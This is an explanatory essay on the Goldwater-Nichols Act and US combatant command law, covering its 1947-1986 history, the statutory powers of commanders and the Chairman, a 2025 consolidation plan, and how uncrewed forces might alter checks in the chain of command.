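# The Goldwater-Nichols Act and the Command of Automated Forces

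## How American forces came to be commanded outside the services

The Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act separates the officers who command American forces in operations from the officers who raise and equip them. It is named for Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona and Representative William Nichols of Alabama, and President Ronald Reagan signed it on October 1, 1986. Before then, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had a large say in how their units fought, even where the law gave them no say. Since then, a handful of officers who lead joint headquarters outside the services have directed American operations.

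The President is commander in chief. The Secretary of Defense, a civilian whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, heads the Department of Defense and is next in the chain of command. ("Secretary of War" has been a secondary title for the office since September 2025.) Below the Secretary are the combatant commanders, four-star officers who each head a combatant command. A combatant command is a joint headquarters that commands forces from several services, for a region such as Europe or a function such as cyber operations. There were eleven of these commands in 2026.

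The remaining two posts carry high rank but no operational authority, the legal power to direct forces in military operations. A service chief, such as the Chief of Staff of the Army or the Chief of Naval Operations, prepares forces that others will command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are a council of the Chairman, a vice chairman, the service chiefs and the head of the National Guard Bureau. The Chairman is the country's highest-ranking officer and the principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary of Defense, but he commands no forces, for reasons that go back to the Second World War.

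### The compromise of 1947

When the United States entered the Second World War, the Army's War Department and the separate Navy Department had no common superior below the President. Franklin Roosevelt created the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 1942, mainly to give the British chiefs counterparts to deal with. The wartime chiefs adopted a rule of unanimity, according to *Has It Worked?* (2001), a history by James Locher, who led the Senate's staff work on the 1986 Act. When Admiral William Leahy remarked that the chiefs seemed to stand three to one on a question of steel for warships, Admiral Ernest King answered that they did not vote on anything that touched the Navy's interests. Dwight Eisenhower was the single commander in Europe, but the Pacific had two commanders because the services could not agree on one.

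After the war, President Harry Truman backed the Army's plan for a single department with a single chief of staff. The Navy and the Marine Corps fought it. They objected partly on principle, because the Navy had a long tradition of independent command at sea, but Locher thinks fear came to matter more. The Navy expected to lose aviation to the new Air Force, and the Marines thought the plan might eliminate their service. Congress took the Navy's side. Members worried that a well-organized executive would put them at a disadvantage, and they had more bargaining power over shipyards and bases when military authority was scattered. So some of the disorder that later reformers complained about was deliberate, and it served as a check on the executive despite its drawbacks.

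*The National Security Act of 1947* created a Secretary of Defense with limited power. It gave the Secretary "general direction, authority, and control" over the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, but the same section required that they continue as "individual executive departments." Each service's civilian secretary kept every power that the Act did not specifically give to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary could appoint three special assistants but could not form a military staff. The Act also established the Joint Chiefs in law, but without a chairman. An amendment in 1949 created the Department of Defense, added a Chairman without a vote, and removed the service secretaries from the cabinet.

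### The law of 1958 and what became of it

Eisenhower, by then President, returned to the problem in April 1958. His *Special Message to the Congress on Reorganization of the Defense Establishment* (1958) described how an order passed from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the secretary of the military department acting as "executive agent" for the command, then to that department's service chief, and finally to the commander in the field. In an emergency, the service secretary delegated his role to the service chief. The head of one service thus issued orders, in the name of the Secretary of Defense, to a commander whose forces came from all the services.

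Each joint command had a component command for each service's forces, led by an officer from that service. The joint commander had less than full command over these components, and some of his powers took effect only in an emergency. Eisenhower wanted to remove the service secretaries and chiefs from the chain of command entirely and to prevent anyone below the Secretary of Defense from adding forces to a command or taking them away.

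Eisenhower presented this as a gain for civilian control as well as for efficiency. "When military responsibility is unclear, civilian control is uncertain," he wrote. He seems to have meant that a President cannot hold anyone to account for an order that several offices have handled. He noted that opponents of each earlier reform had feared the opposite, warning that a single military leader, as principal adviser to the President and the Secretary, would threaten free institutions. Eisenhower gave this warning little weight, but it resurfaced in the 1980s.

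Congress gave President Eisenhower most of what he asked for. The *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1958* placed forces assigned to a combatant command under the "full operational command" of its commander, and only the Secretary of Defense, with the President's approval, could authorize their transfer out of it. There were eight combatant commands at the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eisenhower and the Eight Warlords*. The military departments continued to administer the assigned forces, including their pay, training and supply. Congress rewrote the duties of the service chiefs so that they would "exercise supervision" over their services, and only in a manner consistent with the combatant commanders' authority. It also ruled out a single chief of staff over the armed forces and an overall general staff.

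On paper, then, the services lost operational command in 1958, twenty-eight years before Goldwater-Nichols. Why did Congress have to do it again?

One reason was a directive in which Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy, putting the new law into effect, wrote that the chain of command ran from the President to the Secretary "and through the Joint Chiefs of Staff" to the commanders. The Act did not put the Joint Chiefs in the chain, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* (2011) points out. Since most of the Joint Chiefs were service chiefs, the directive put the services back in the chain of command, now as a committee. In fairness to McElroy, Eisenhower himself had expected, in his message, that the Joint Chiefs would issue orders to the commands in the Secretary's name, a role that could easily give them a say in those orders.

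The other reason was that the services still controlled officers' careers, money and equipment. General David Jones, who led American air forces in Europe before becoming Chairman, said he had answered to two bosses there, the joint commander for Europe and the Air Force's chief of staff. The chief of staff assigned and rewarded his people and controlled his money and equipment. Jones reckoned this gave the chief of staff "nine times the influence" of the joint commander. Staff officers felt the same pressure. General George Crist, who headed Central Command in the mid-1980s, told Congress that nobody had volunteered for any of the thousand posts at his headquarters, and Locher reports that naval officers of the time regarded a joint assignment as the end of a career. Joint commanders had legal command, but it was weak because their subordinates' promotions depended on someone else. Locher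 concludes that the departments "never complied" with the 1958 provision. He was a partisan of reform, but Jones and Crist spoke from firsthand experience.

### Iran, Beirut and Grenada

Three operations turned this complaint about organization into a case for legislation. In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue fifty-three Americans whom Iran was holding in Tehran. Eight helicopters set out for a landing site in Iran code-named Desert One. Six arrived, but one of those had a mechanical failure, and the commander called off the mission because five were too few. As the force was leaving, a helicopter struck a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died.

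No standing joint organization could have mounted such a raid, so planners assembled a force from units that had trained separately and first met in the desert. Locher quotes the senior officer at the site, Colonel James Kyle, who recalled four commanders without visible identification, with incompatible radios and no agreed plan. The services had had six months to prepare and still had not settled who was in charge on the ground at Desert One. These problems do not explain why the helicopters broke down, and the mission might have failed even under a perfect chain of command.

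The 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut raised a different problem, that of a commander responsible for forces he did not control. Lebanon was in European Command's area. Its commander, like every joint commander, reached his units through component commands, each led by a senior officer from one service whose chief was inclined to protect him. Critics called this layer "the wall of the component." The services could also send units into the region without asking the joint commander. By Locher's account, an investigation after the bombing found that thirty-one units had gone to Beirut without his knowledge. Nobody could sensibly have held him answerable for the safety of everyone there when he did not know who was there, though the finding does not show that a shorter chain of command would have stopped the attack.

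The American invasion of Grenada the same year succeeded, but in several instances the services could not talk to one another because their equipment was incompatible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Each service had bought radios for its own use years before the operation, so no order from the commander on the day could have fixed the problem. Jones's point about the two bosses applies to equipment as well as promotions.

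### From General Jones to the final votes

Jones opened the campaign on February 3, 1982, a few months before he retired as Chairman, when he told the House Armed Services Committee that the country lacked an adequate military organization. The Joint Chiefs were "basically a committee," he said. They gave advice when all five agreed, so each service had a veto in practice, and no chief could easily argue that money should go to a service other than his own. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, who was appearing with Jones to discuss the budget and was busy with Reagan's rearmament program, had not expected the speech.

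The chiefs of the Army and the Air Force supported reform, while the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps opposed it, much as their predecessors had in 1947. By the middle of 1983 the two supporters had retired, and all five Joint Chiefs opposed reform. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former Chairman, made the sharpest case against changing the law. He argued that the Chairman already had, with respect to those in uniform, "all the authority he is willing to take," which implied that the law was adequate and the officers lacked the nerve to use it. The years after 1958 partly support Moorer, since the law Congress had passed by then was a good one and still failed. But they also suggest that lack of nerve was not the only problem, because the Chairman was bound to unanimous advice and the commanders' subordinates looked to a service for their next job, which made it hard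 for either the Chairman or the commanders to exert authority.

Navy Secretary John Lehman had another objection. He charged that strengthening the Chairman at the expense of the services would mean "a Prussian-style general staff," a corps of staff officers under one chief with control over the whole military. Eisenhower had dismissed this fear, which was more about power than efficiency. In February 1985 six former Secretaries of Defense, among them Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger, endorsed reform, including a Chairman who would be principal military adviser in his own right. They thought such a Chairman, whom critics saw as a threat to the Secretary's authority, would help the Secretary.

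The House had passed a first bill on the Joint Chiefs in August 1982, but the Senate did not follow because John Tower, then chairman of its Armed Services Committee, opposed the idea. Goldwater took over the committee in 1985 and joined forces with its senior Democrat, Sam Nunn of Georgia. In October the committee published a 645-page staff study that Locher had directed. Some of its options were deliberately extreme. One would have abolished the Joint Chiefs in favor of a council of officers on their last tours before retirement, and another would have ranked the combatant commanders above the service chiefs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Nunn intended these options to make the real bill look mild by comparison.

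Support also came from a commission that Reagan had set up under David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and former deputy secretary of defense. The Packard Commission focused mostly on how the Pentagon buys weapons, but its chapter on command recommended roughly what Goldwater and Nunn wanted: a stronger Chairman and stronger combatant commanders. This made it easier for Reagan to back reorganization over Weinberger's objections, which he did in a radio address in April 1986. Most of the chiefs had argued against the bill to Goldwater and Nunn in person on the evening of February 3, before the Senate committee began to work through it. Eight letters from military leaders reached the committee the next morning, and only the one from the new Chairman, Admiral William Crowe, supported the bill.

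Both chambers passed their bills by wide margins, but they voted on different texts. The House approved its bill by 383 to 27 on November 20, 1985, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 379* (1985). That bill dealt with the Joint Chiefs. It gave the Chairman a longer term, a deputy, and the right to advise the President independently of the other chiefs. The Senate voted 95 to 0 for a much broader reorganization of the Defense Department on May 7, 1986, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 474* (1986). Before the Senate vote, the White House had asked for changes. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1986), it objected to a clause that would have ended a Chairman's term within six months of a new President's arrival, arguing that this could politicize the military.

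Negotiators from the two chambers then wrote a compromise. Their conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (1986), kept the House bill's original title, about strengthening the Chairman, although the text now covered much more. The Los Angeles Times article *Senate OKs Sweeping Military Reform Bill* reported that the Senate passed the compromise by voice vote in September, despite a warning from Senator John Glenn, a former Marine, that it could undermine the Marine Corps as a strike force. Reagan called the law "a milestone" in his *Statement on Signing the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (1986).

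### What Congress said it was for

The long title of the U.S. Congress' *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (1986) is a list of aims, which a section on policy repeats as eight numbered purposes:

1. to reorganize the department and strengthen civilian authority in it;
2. to improve the military advice that the President, the National Security Council and the Secretary receive;
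3. to place clear responsibility on the combatant commanders for their missions;
4. to ensure that their authority is "fully commensurate" with that responsibility;
5. to increase attention to strategy and to contingency planning;
6. to use defense resources more efficiently;
7. to improve the management of joint officers, those who serve in posts outside their own service;
8. to make military operations more effective and the department better run.

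The act's first purpose is to strengthen civilian authority, yet two of the next three strengthen the combatant commanders, who are generals and admirals. The reformers saw no conflict in this. The services had constrained both the Secretary and the combatant commanders, so power taken from the services could go to both. Whether it did was later disputed. The last part of the bill that the two sides fought over was the seventh purpose, officer management, though it looks administrative. Locher observes that whatever laws Congress passed, little would change if the services kept complete control of promotions and assignments. That was the lesson of 1958, and it explains why the new law covered officers' careers as well as commanders' powers.

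Congress also wrote all eight purposes for forces made up of people. It was deciding which officers other officers would obey, and it had no reason in 1986 to plan for units with hardly anyone in them. If machines come to do most of the work of soldiers, crews and staff officers, the same arrangement might leave more unchecked power in a few posts. The effect may differ for a commander's power over subordinates, a commander's power over civilian superiors, and the power a President or Secretary has through the commander.

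## What a combatant commander can order

A combatant commander's power comes from two short sections of federal law, both dating from the 1986 Act. Section 162 determines which forces the commander has and who gives him orders, and section 164 determines what he may do with those forces. The powers are broad, but most last only until the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise.

### Forces and the chain above the commander

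Under section 162 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, the Secretary of Defense directs the military departments to assign "specified forces" to each combatant command, in line with a force structure that the President prescribes. Any force they do not assign stays with its department. Once assigned, a force can move to another command only on the Secretary's authority, under procedures that the President has approved. A combatant commander therefore cannot choose his own forces, and has to request another destroyer if he wants one.

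Congress loosened these rules in 2016. The original text required the departments to assign "all forces," with some exceptions, and placed every force operating in a region under that region's commander by default. Congress seems to have written the regional rule in response to the unannounced units in Beirut. The default now covers only forces assigned to the command, so a unit that operates in the region without being assigned does not automatically fall under its commander. The change may matter little in practice, because the Secretary could make exceptions under the old wording and can still place a visiting unit under the regional commander by order.

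Under section 162, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the combatant commander. It excludes the service chiefs and service secretaries. The Department of Defense directive *Functions of the DoD* (2002) directed the Secretary to keep the service secretaries "informed" of operations that affect their responsibilities, a much smaller role than the services had when orders ran through the Joint Chiefs. Orders now pass through the Chairman, who only relays them.

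Congress removed the services from the chain of command in 1986 but let the President rearrange it. The chain runs this way "unless otherwise directed by the President," and section 162 sets no conditions on this exception. A President can give an order directly to a combatant commander, or send it through someone other than the Secretary, without a time limit or a written finding.

### Powers inside the command

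Section 164 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* lists what a combatant commander may do with the forces he has. He may:

- give "authoritative direction" on all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics;
- set the chain of command below him;
- organize and employ the forces "as he considers necessary" for the command's missions;
- assign command functions to subordinate commanders;
- coordinate and approve administration, support and discipline, as far as the missions require;
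- take part in selecting subordinate commanders and staff, suspend officers, and convene courts-martial.

The last item deals with General Jones's complaint about serving two bosses. An officer needs a combatant commander's agreement to lead a command directly below him, such as a component command. The combatant commander also evaluates each of these officers and sends the evaluation to the officer's service secretary and to the Chairman. He may suspend any officer assigned to his combatant command. He can convene a court-martial for a member of any service, though the court decides on guilt.

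These powers do not give the commander full control over careers. The commander can veto a candidate for a subordinate command, but the Secretary can waive that veto in the national interest. After suspending an officer, the commander can only recommend a new assignment. The services and the civilians above them largely control promotions. Even so, an officer who ignores a combatant commander today runs a much greater risk than one who did so in 1980.

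Congress also anticipated that the services might weaken the commander's authority again, as they had after 1958. Section 164 requires the Secretary to ensure that each commander has enough authority over his forces to command them effectively. A commander who thinks he has too little must "promptly inform the Secretary of Defense." Because the law makes this a duty, an officer may find it easier to complain about the services.

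### Command authority, operational control and tactical control

Commanders and their lawyers distinguish three levels of authority over a force. The widest is combatant command authority, the whole set of powers in section 164. Only a combatant commander holds it, and he cannot delegate or transfer it, according to *Authorities* (2016), a Joint Staff training paper for joint headquarters. It includes the power to redirect supplies and support from one service's units to another's, although commanders seldom use that power in peacetime.

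Operational control is narrower than combatant command authority. An officer who has it can organize and employ forces, assign them tasks and choose their objectives. Operational control does not by itself cover logistics, administration, discipline, unit training or a unit's internal organization. Tactical control is narrower still, and covers only the detailed and usually local direction of movements needed for a particular task. A combatant commander can delegate both operational and tactical control to officers inside his command, who can delegate them further down.

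Berry (2010), in *Understanding OPCON*, found that fellow officers often misunderstood the limits of operational control (OPCON). He imagined a joint commander with operational control of three Army brigades and one Marine unit. The commander may put the Marines under the tactical control of a brigade commander, which leaves three direct subordinates instead of four. Many officers believed the commander could also break up the Marine unit and distribute its parts. Berry argued that this was not allowed, because operational control does not include the authority to change a unit's internal organization. The rationale is that a unit fights best in the form in which its service built and trained it.

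Combatant commanders often fight with borrowed forces, over which they may hold only operational control. Berry gives the example of Marine units that deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan, which passed from the operational control of Pacific Command to that of Central Command. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense, not the commanders themselves, can authorize such a transfer.

Section 164 does not mention operational control or tactical control. Both terms come from joint doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Capstone Series* describes as official advice, with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations." That does not let a commander enlarge his own authority whenever he judges it wise. When the Secretary lends a force under operational control, the limits of that control apply because the Secretary ordered them. Berry similarly says that a commander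 needs a grant of authority from somewhere and cannot claim one just because no rule forbids it.

### One order, from the President to a ship

Suppose a coastal missile battery in Central Command's region has been firing on merchant ships, and the President decides to destroy it. A Navy destroyer already assigned to the command will carry out the attack.

Everyone in uniform, from a four-star commander to a sailor at a console, can refuse an order on much the same ground, that it is illegal. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, punishes disobedience of a lawful order. Military courts presume that an order to carry out a military duty is lawful. This presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners, and a person who carries out such an order cannot use a superior's command as an excuse. An officer who considers an order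 unwise may object but must then obey. An officer who thinks an order is probably illegal, but is not certain, refuses at his own risk.

The President starts the process and can change or cancel the order at any point, and nobody in the chain of command has the authority to overrule him. He can also set limits that bind everyone below him. In March 2011, the President decided against sending ground troops into Libya, and the Joint Staff cites this as a policy that shaped how operations there were planned.

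The Secretary turns the decision into a written order, usually called an execute order. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, notes that such orders may limit the mission. The Secretary can influence the attack a good deal by choosing which forces take part and what they may not do, and can delay it by asking for more options. The Secretary cannot launch a new mission alone, since section 164 requires the President's approval for missions that the Secretary assigns. As a civilian, the Secretary would not face a court-martial for refusing to pass on the President's order, but the President could dismiss the Secretary or use the exception in section 162 to call the commander directly.

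The commander of Central Command then decides how to carry out the mission, within what the order allows. He might use the destroyer instead of aircraft, or wait for a better time. He may set tighter limits on the use of force than the Secretary did, if he notifies the Secretary, and he may request looser ones. If he believes he has too little authority over the ships he needs, he must report this, but section 164 does not let him suspend the mission while he waits for an answer.

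If the commander refuses outright, the President can replace him. A December 2025 amendment to section 164 (U.S. Code, *Commanders of combatant commands*) requires the President to give Congress the reason within five days after removing a combatant commander or transferring him early. By the time Congress learns the reason, the commander's successor may have carried out the order.

The order then goes to the component command, in this case U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* uses as its example. Its admiral assigns the task to the destroyer and coordinates it with other ships. He may recommend a different ship or tighten the limits again. Before 1986, the Navy's own leadership could have influenced the operation at this stage. The admiral still deals with the Chief of Naval Operations on matters such as personnel and unit training,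 but that gives the chief no authority over the attack. If the admiral stalls, the combatant commander can suspend him.

The ship's captain, at the end of the chain of command, chooses the firing position and the moment to fire, and he may have to hold fire if the facts have changed. If a crowd of civilians has gathered around the battery since the President lawfully ordered the attack, it may have become illegal under the law of armed conflict. The captain also depends on his crew to navigate and to prepare and fire the weapons. Crew members have no say in the mission, but each must refuse a patently illegal order, and the captain could not fire without at least some of them.

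Everyone below the President can therefore add restrictions or raise objections, and several can cause delay, but almost none of them has a legal right to refuse.

### The same order to an uncrewed unit

A group of uncrewed boats might take the destroyer's place, steering themselves to a firing position and launching missiles at a target on command. Nothing in section 162 or section 164 depends on how many people a force contains, so the law treats the boats and the destroyer alike. In practice, the lower part of the chain of command could look quite different.

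| Step | With uncrewed boats | What keeps the step in place |
|---|---|---|
| President decides | Remains | The Constitution |
| Secretary issues the order | Remains | Section 162, unless the President directs otherwise |
| Combatant commander plans and directs | Remains | Sections 162 and 164 |
| Component command assigns the task | Remains if the combatant commander wants it | The combatant commander's choice, subject to the Secretary |
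| Unit commander checks the facts and gives the firing order | Could move to an operator ashore, or disappear | The design of the weapon, and policy on its use |
| Crew carries out the order | Mostly disappears | The need for human labor |

Congress fixed the upper steps in the table, and a commander cannot remove them. But section 164 lets him set the chain of command beneath him and organize his forces as he considers necessary. This difference is easy to miss with a crewed ship. He could take the boats away from the naval component and put them under an officer at his own headquarters, unless the Secretary objected.

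He could do the same with a destroyer today, but this is unattractive, presumably because a crew of about three hundred people needs a naval organization to train, supply, discipline and replace them. That reason weakens when nobody is on board, although people would still have to maintain the boats, load them and keep them connected. The case for protecting a unit's internal organization also weakens, because splitting the boats into smaller groups does little harm if they are interchangeable and gain nothing from having worked together.

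The unit commander's step depends on how engineers build the system. They might require an operator to look at the target and approve the launch. That operator would share the captain's duty to refuse a patently illegal order, and would have to notice the crowd around the battery from whatever the sensors show. Or they might let headquarters transmit the order straight to the boats, so that nobody between the combatant commander's staff and the missile could refuse it. Software has no duties under the Uniform Code and cannot face a court-martial. A programmer could build in a rule that blocks certain attacks, but its value would depend on who had the authority and the password to switch it off.

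Some of the combatant commander's formal powers would matter less with automated forces. He could not suspend or court-martial an automated boat, and he would not need to, because a commander uses these powers to get reliable obedience from people who might do something else. His power over the force could grow even though his legal powers stayed the same.

### What a commander may do without a new order

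A combatant commander's missions come from the President, or from the Secretary with the President's approval. In 2016 Congress added a list of primary duties to section 164, one of which is "to take actions, as necessary, to deter conflict." This duty is a weak basis for a commander to order a show of force that nobody asked for, because under the same list he commands forces "as directed by the Secretary and approved by the President." The Secretary can also order him to stop as soon as he learns of it.

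Self-defense is the main exception. Under the standing rules of engagement, the general rules on when American forces may use force, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit and other American forces nearby against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent" (Department of Defense, 2023). Intent is a matter of judgment, so a ship's captain has discretion when a fast boat approaches and does not answer the radio. The rules date from June 2005 and were still in effect in 2020, according to the *Operational Law Handbook*. The department released their basic text in response to a freedom-of-information request.

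A commander needs a mission for other uses of force abroad, but once he has one, the rules are permissive. He may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless an approved measure restricts it or it requires approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander. The Secretary reserves certain actions for his own approval, and regional commanders may add rules to suit conditions in their area.

The default is reversed for most operations inside the United States. When forces support civilian authorities or defend American territory on land, they need the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that the domestic rules do not already approve. Air and sea defense of the country normally follows the overseas rules. A commander who wanted to turn his forces on his own country would therefore begin with much less discretion than he has abroad, but the rule's effect depends on subordinates who know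 it and will act on it.

Automation makes self-defense harder to interpret. The 2005 rules were written for a unit with a commander and members who may be in danger. A group of uncrewed boats has no crew to protect, so the right to defend the unit would mostly mean protecting equipment or other American forces nearby. A captain judges hostile intent for one ship. If an officer at headquarters made that judgment for two hundred boats, or approved a software setting that made it, self-defense, the widest power to act without orders, would cover far more weapons at once.

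### One commander in each command, and no commander over all of them

Within each command, the statute concentrates authority in one officer so that someone can fairly be held responsible for what its forces do. But no combatant commander has authority over another, so if one needs another's help, their common superior, in practice the Secretary, has to designate which of them is in support. A commander's missions, like his forces, can be reassigned. When President Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in December 2018, he gave it the space responsibilities that had belonged to the commander of Strategic Command. This took a short memorandum, reprinted in the U.S. Code, and a notice to Congress.

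This division is partly practical, since one headquarters could hardly run operations in Europe, the Pacific and space at the same time. It is also partly political, since Congress still did not want one officer to command all the armed forces. A combatant commander who defied the civilians above him would have, at most, the forces in his own command, and the Secretary could lawfully order the other ten commanders to oppose him. The protection this offers would depend on which forces he had and where they were. A commander with a large automated force near Washington would be more dangerous than one with the same force in the Pacific.

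The division offers no such protection against a President or Secretary who misuses the chain of command. All eleven commanders answer to the same two civilians, and the statute gives no officer between those civilians and the forces a veto over a lawful order. A commander, his staff and his subordinates have to judge for themselves whether an order is lawful, often quickly, and they can be court-martialed if they refuse one that turns out to be lawful.

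## What the Chairman can do without commanding anyone

The Chairman outranks every combatant commander but cannot give any of them an order. In 1986 Congress wanted the President and the Secretary of Defense to hear one clear military opinion, but did not want the officer who gave it to control forces. Many of the questions the President and the Secretary decide still reach them through the Chairman's office, so he can influence orders he cannot issue.

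### From the committee to one officer

Before 1986, the Joint Chiefs collectively served as the principal military adviser, which in General Jones's view gave every service a veto. The U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* chapter now gives that role to the Chairman alone. Under section 151, the service chiefs are still military advisers, but the Chairman does not need their agreement to give advice. He must consult them and the combatant commanders "as necessary," and he tells his civilian superiors about the range of military opinion as he considers appropriate. He also sets the agenda for the chiefs' meetings and determines when they decide an issue.

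The Act also created a Vice Chairman, who ranks second in the armed forces and stands in when the Chairman is away. The early Vice Chairmen could attend the chiefs' meetings but could not vote unless acting as Chairman. Congress made the Vice Chairman a full member of the Joint Chiefs in 1992.

The Joint Staff, the officers and civilians who write plans and papers for the Joint Chiefs, worked for the chiefs as a group until Section 155 put it under the Chairman. He picks its officers from lists that the service secretaries submit, and the U.S. Code requires each candidate to be among the most outstanding officers in his service. The other chiefs can still call on the staff, but only subject to the Chairman's direction. If the Chairman suspends one of its officers and recommends a new assignment, the officer's service must promptly reassign him. A service doesn't have to follow a combatant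 commander's recommendation about an officer, so the Chairman has more control over his own staff than a commander has over his.

### What the law withholds

Section 152 bars the Chairman from exercising military command over the Joint Chiefs "or any of the armed forces." The Secretary may ask him to oversee the combatant commands, but under the U.S. Code's section 163, *Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff*, this confers no command authority. A Chairman who thinks the commander in Europe is making a mistake can telephone him and complain to the Secretary, but the commander can lawfully ignore the call.

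The Chairman does not have a complete monopoly on advice. A service chief who disagrees with him can submit a dissent, which the Chairman must present at the same time as his own advice. In 2016 Congress widened this right. The chiefs previously had to give separate advice when a civilian superior asked for it. Now they may also offer it on their own judgment, individually or together, after informing the Secretary and the Chairman, whose permission they do not need. A chief who has to announce that he is going around the Chairman will probably do so only for serious disagreements.

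Section 155 keeps the 1958 ban on an overall general staff, a prospect that had alarmed John Lehman. It also gives the Joint Staff "no executive authority," so the staff can write orders but not issue them.

Several rules keep the staff from becoming a permanent corps of planners. Its officers come in roughly equal numbers from the Army, from the Navy and Marine Corps, and from the Air Force and Space Force. They normally serve no more than four years and cannot return within two years unless the Secretary approves. These tour limits lapse in a war or a declared national emergency, and the United States has had at least one declared emergency in force since 1979, so they may be weaker than they look. Except in wartime, the staff may have at most 2,250 people, of whom 1,500 may be active-duty troops. An earlier cap of 1,627 took effect in 1988, but Congress repealed it in 1990, and no replacement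 was in force until the end of 2019.

### Where influence comes from

Under section 163, the President may direct that communications between civilian leaders and the combatant commanders go through the Chairman. This covers reports from the commanders as well as orders to them. The Chairman cannot lawfully change an order that he relays, but he sees it before the commander does. He can ask the Secretary whether a vague phrase is deliberate, or urge him to reconsider the order. He may also learn of a commander's bad news before the Secretary does.

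Drafting probably matters more. Section 155 does not mention orders, but by long practice the Joint Staff writes many of the ones the Secretary signs. For the destroyer and the missile battery, the Secretary would probably have received a draft that already set out the choice of forces and the limits on them. He could rewrite it, but a Secretary with many such drafts to review will sign most of them unchanged.

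Section 153, which lists the Chairman's functions in the U.S. Code, makes him responsible for preparing "military analysis, options, and plans, as the Chairman considers appropriate," and recommending them to the President and the Secretary. This gives him wide discretion over which military options they see. Civilians can ask for other options, but only if they suspect that others exist.

In 2016 Congress added a duty called "global military integration." The Chairman now advises on ongoing operations and on moving forces between combatant commands to meet threats that cross their boundaries. If Central Command and Pacific Command both want the same aircraft carrier, each commander will argue for his own region, and the Chairman is the one senior officer whose job is to compare the two claims. The Secretary still decides, but a commander who loses the carrier this year and will want it next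 year has a good reason to stay on good terms with the Chairman.

The same law replaced the Chairman's two-year terms, which the President could renew twice, with a single four-year term. That presumably made him a little more independent, since he no longer needs reappointment every two years, though the President can still remove him at any time.

Reconnaissance is a more specific example. In 2017 Congress told the Chairman to take over the work of a Strategic Command component that handled intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance for the whole military. A new office in the Joint Staff now coordinates the combatant commands' reconnaissance plans and recommends to the Secretary how to divide the aircraft and sensors among them. Unlike Strategic Command, the Joint Staff has no authority to command, but its recommendation can determine which commanders can see what is happening in their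 regions.

Some critics think this arrangement is too slow for a large war. Peters, in *It's Time To Restructure the U.S. Military's Command Plan*, calls for reconsidering the Joint Staff's role in coordinating global operations during a conflict. *Form Follows Function*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes two additional deputy secretaries of defense, one for current operations and one for future ones, with authority over parts of the department. They would make many of the day-to-day decisions that now go to the Secretary. The Chairman would still advise, but civilians with more time to read his drafts would settle more of the disputes.

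### The plan to cut eleven commands to eight

The Chairman's advice also affects how many officers hold operational authority. The President sets up combatant commands through the Unified Command Plan, which gives each command its missions and boundaries. Under section 161, in the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* chapter, the Chairman must review every command at least once every two years and recommend changes to the President through the Secretary. Congress has no part in this review (Congressional Research Service, 2021), but the President must normally notify it within 60 days after a major change.

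In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plan calls for major power shifts within U.S. military* described such a recommendation in the making. Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked that spring for better ways to command and control troops. The Joint Staff drew up the answer under the Chairman, General Dan Caine. It would have regrouped the eleven commands as follows:

| Proposed command | Existing commands it would cover |
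|---|---|
| International Command | Central, European and Africa Commands |
| Americas Command | Northern and Southern Commands |
| Six commands left as they were | Indo-Pacific, Cyber, Special Operations, Space, Strategic and Transportation Commands |

Five officers who answered directly to the Secretary would have answered to two new commanders instead. One officer would have held operational authority across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Each new commander would have had more forces, and the Secretary would have had fewer other commanders to turn to if one defied him.

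The way the options reached Hegseth illustrates the Chairman's influence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, senior officers considered about two dozen other concepts. Caine was expected to present one preferred plan and at least two alternatives, so Hegseth would see only a few of the ideas. Top officers at the affected commands were still waiting for details. This account comes from anonymous officials, and Hegseth's team declined to comment.

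However, the plan does not look like a simple grab for power by the Chairman, because it could also reduce his role. If Central Command and European Command wanted the same ships, the head of International Command could settle the dispute without the Secretary, and the Chairman would have one less decision to advise on. Officials also considered giving him much more power by letting him command forces, possibly through a Pentagon headquarters called Joint Task Force War that could control operations anywhere in a conflict. Two officials said the concept seemed murky, and the headquarters did badly in exercises. Congress would also have had to amend the 1986 Act to let the Chairman command forces. Section 163 lets the President give him duties that assist with command, but only within section 152's ban on commanding forces.

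Cutting the number of commands needed only the approval of Hegseth and President Trump, so Congress used the annual defense bill to slow the change. The bill withheld funds for it until at least 60 days after the Pentagon had submitted a detailed blueprint, including the costs and the effect on alliances. Trump signed the bill on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

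The plan had not taken effect by September 2026, and there seems to be no public record of Hegseth adopting or rejecting it. When he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counted it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which means the other eleven still existed. Indo-Pacific Command, one of the eleven, had become Pacific Command again in June, according to *Fair winds, INDOPACOM* (Simkins, 2026).

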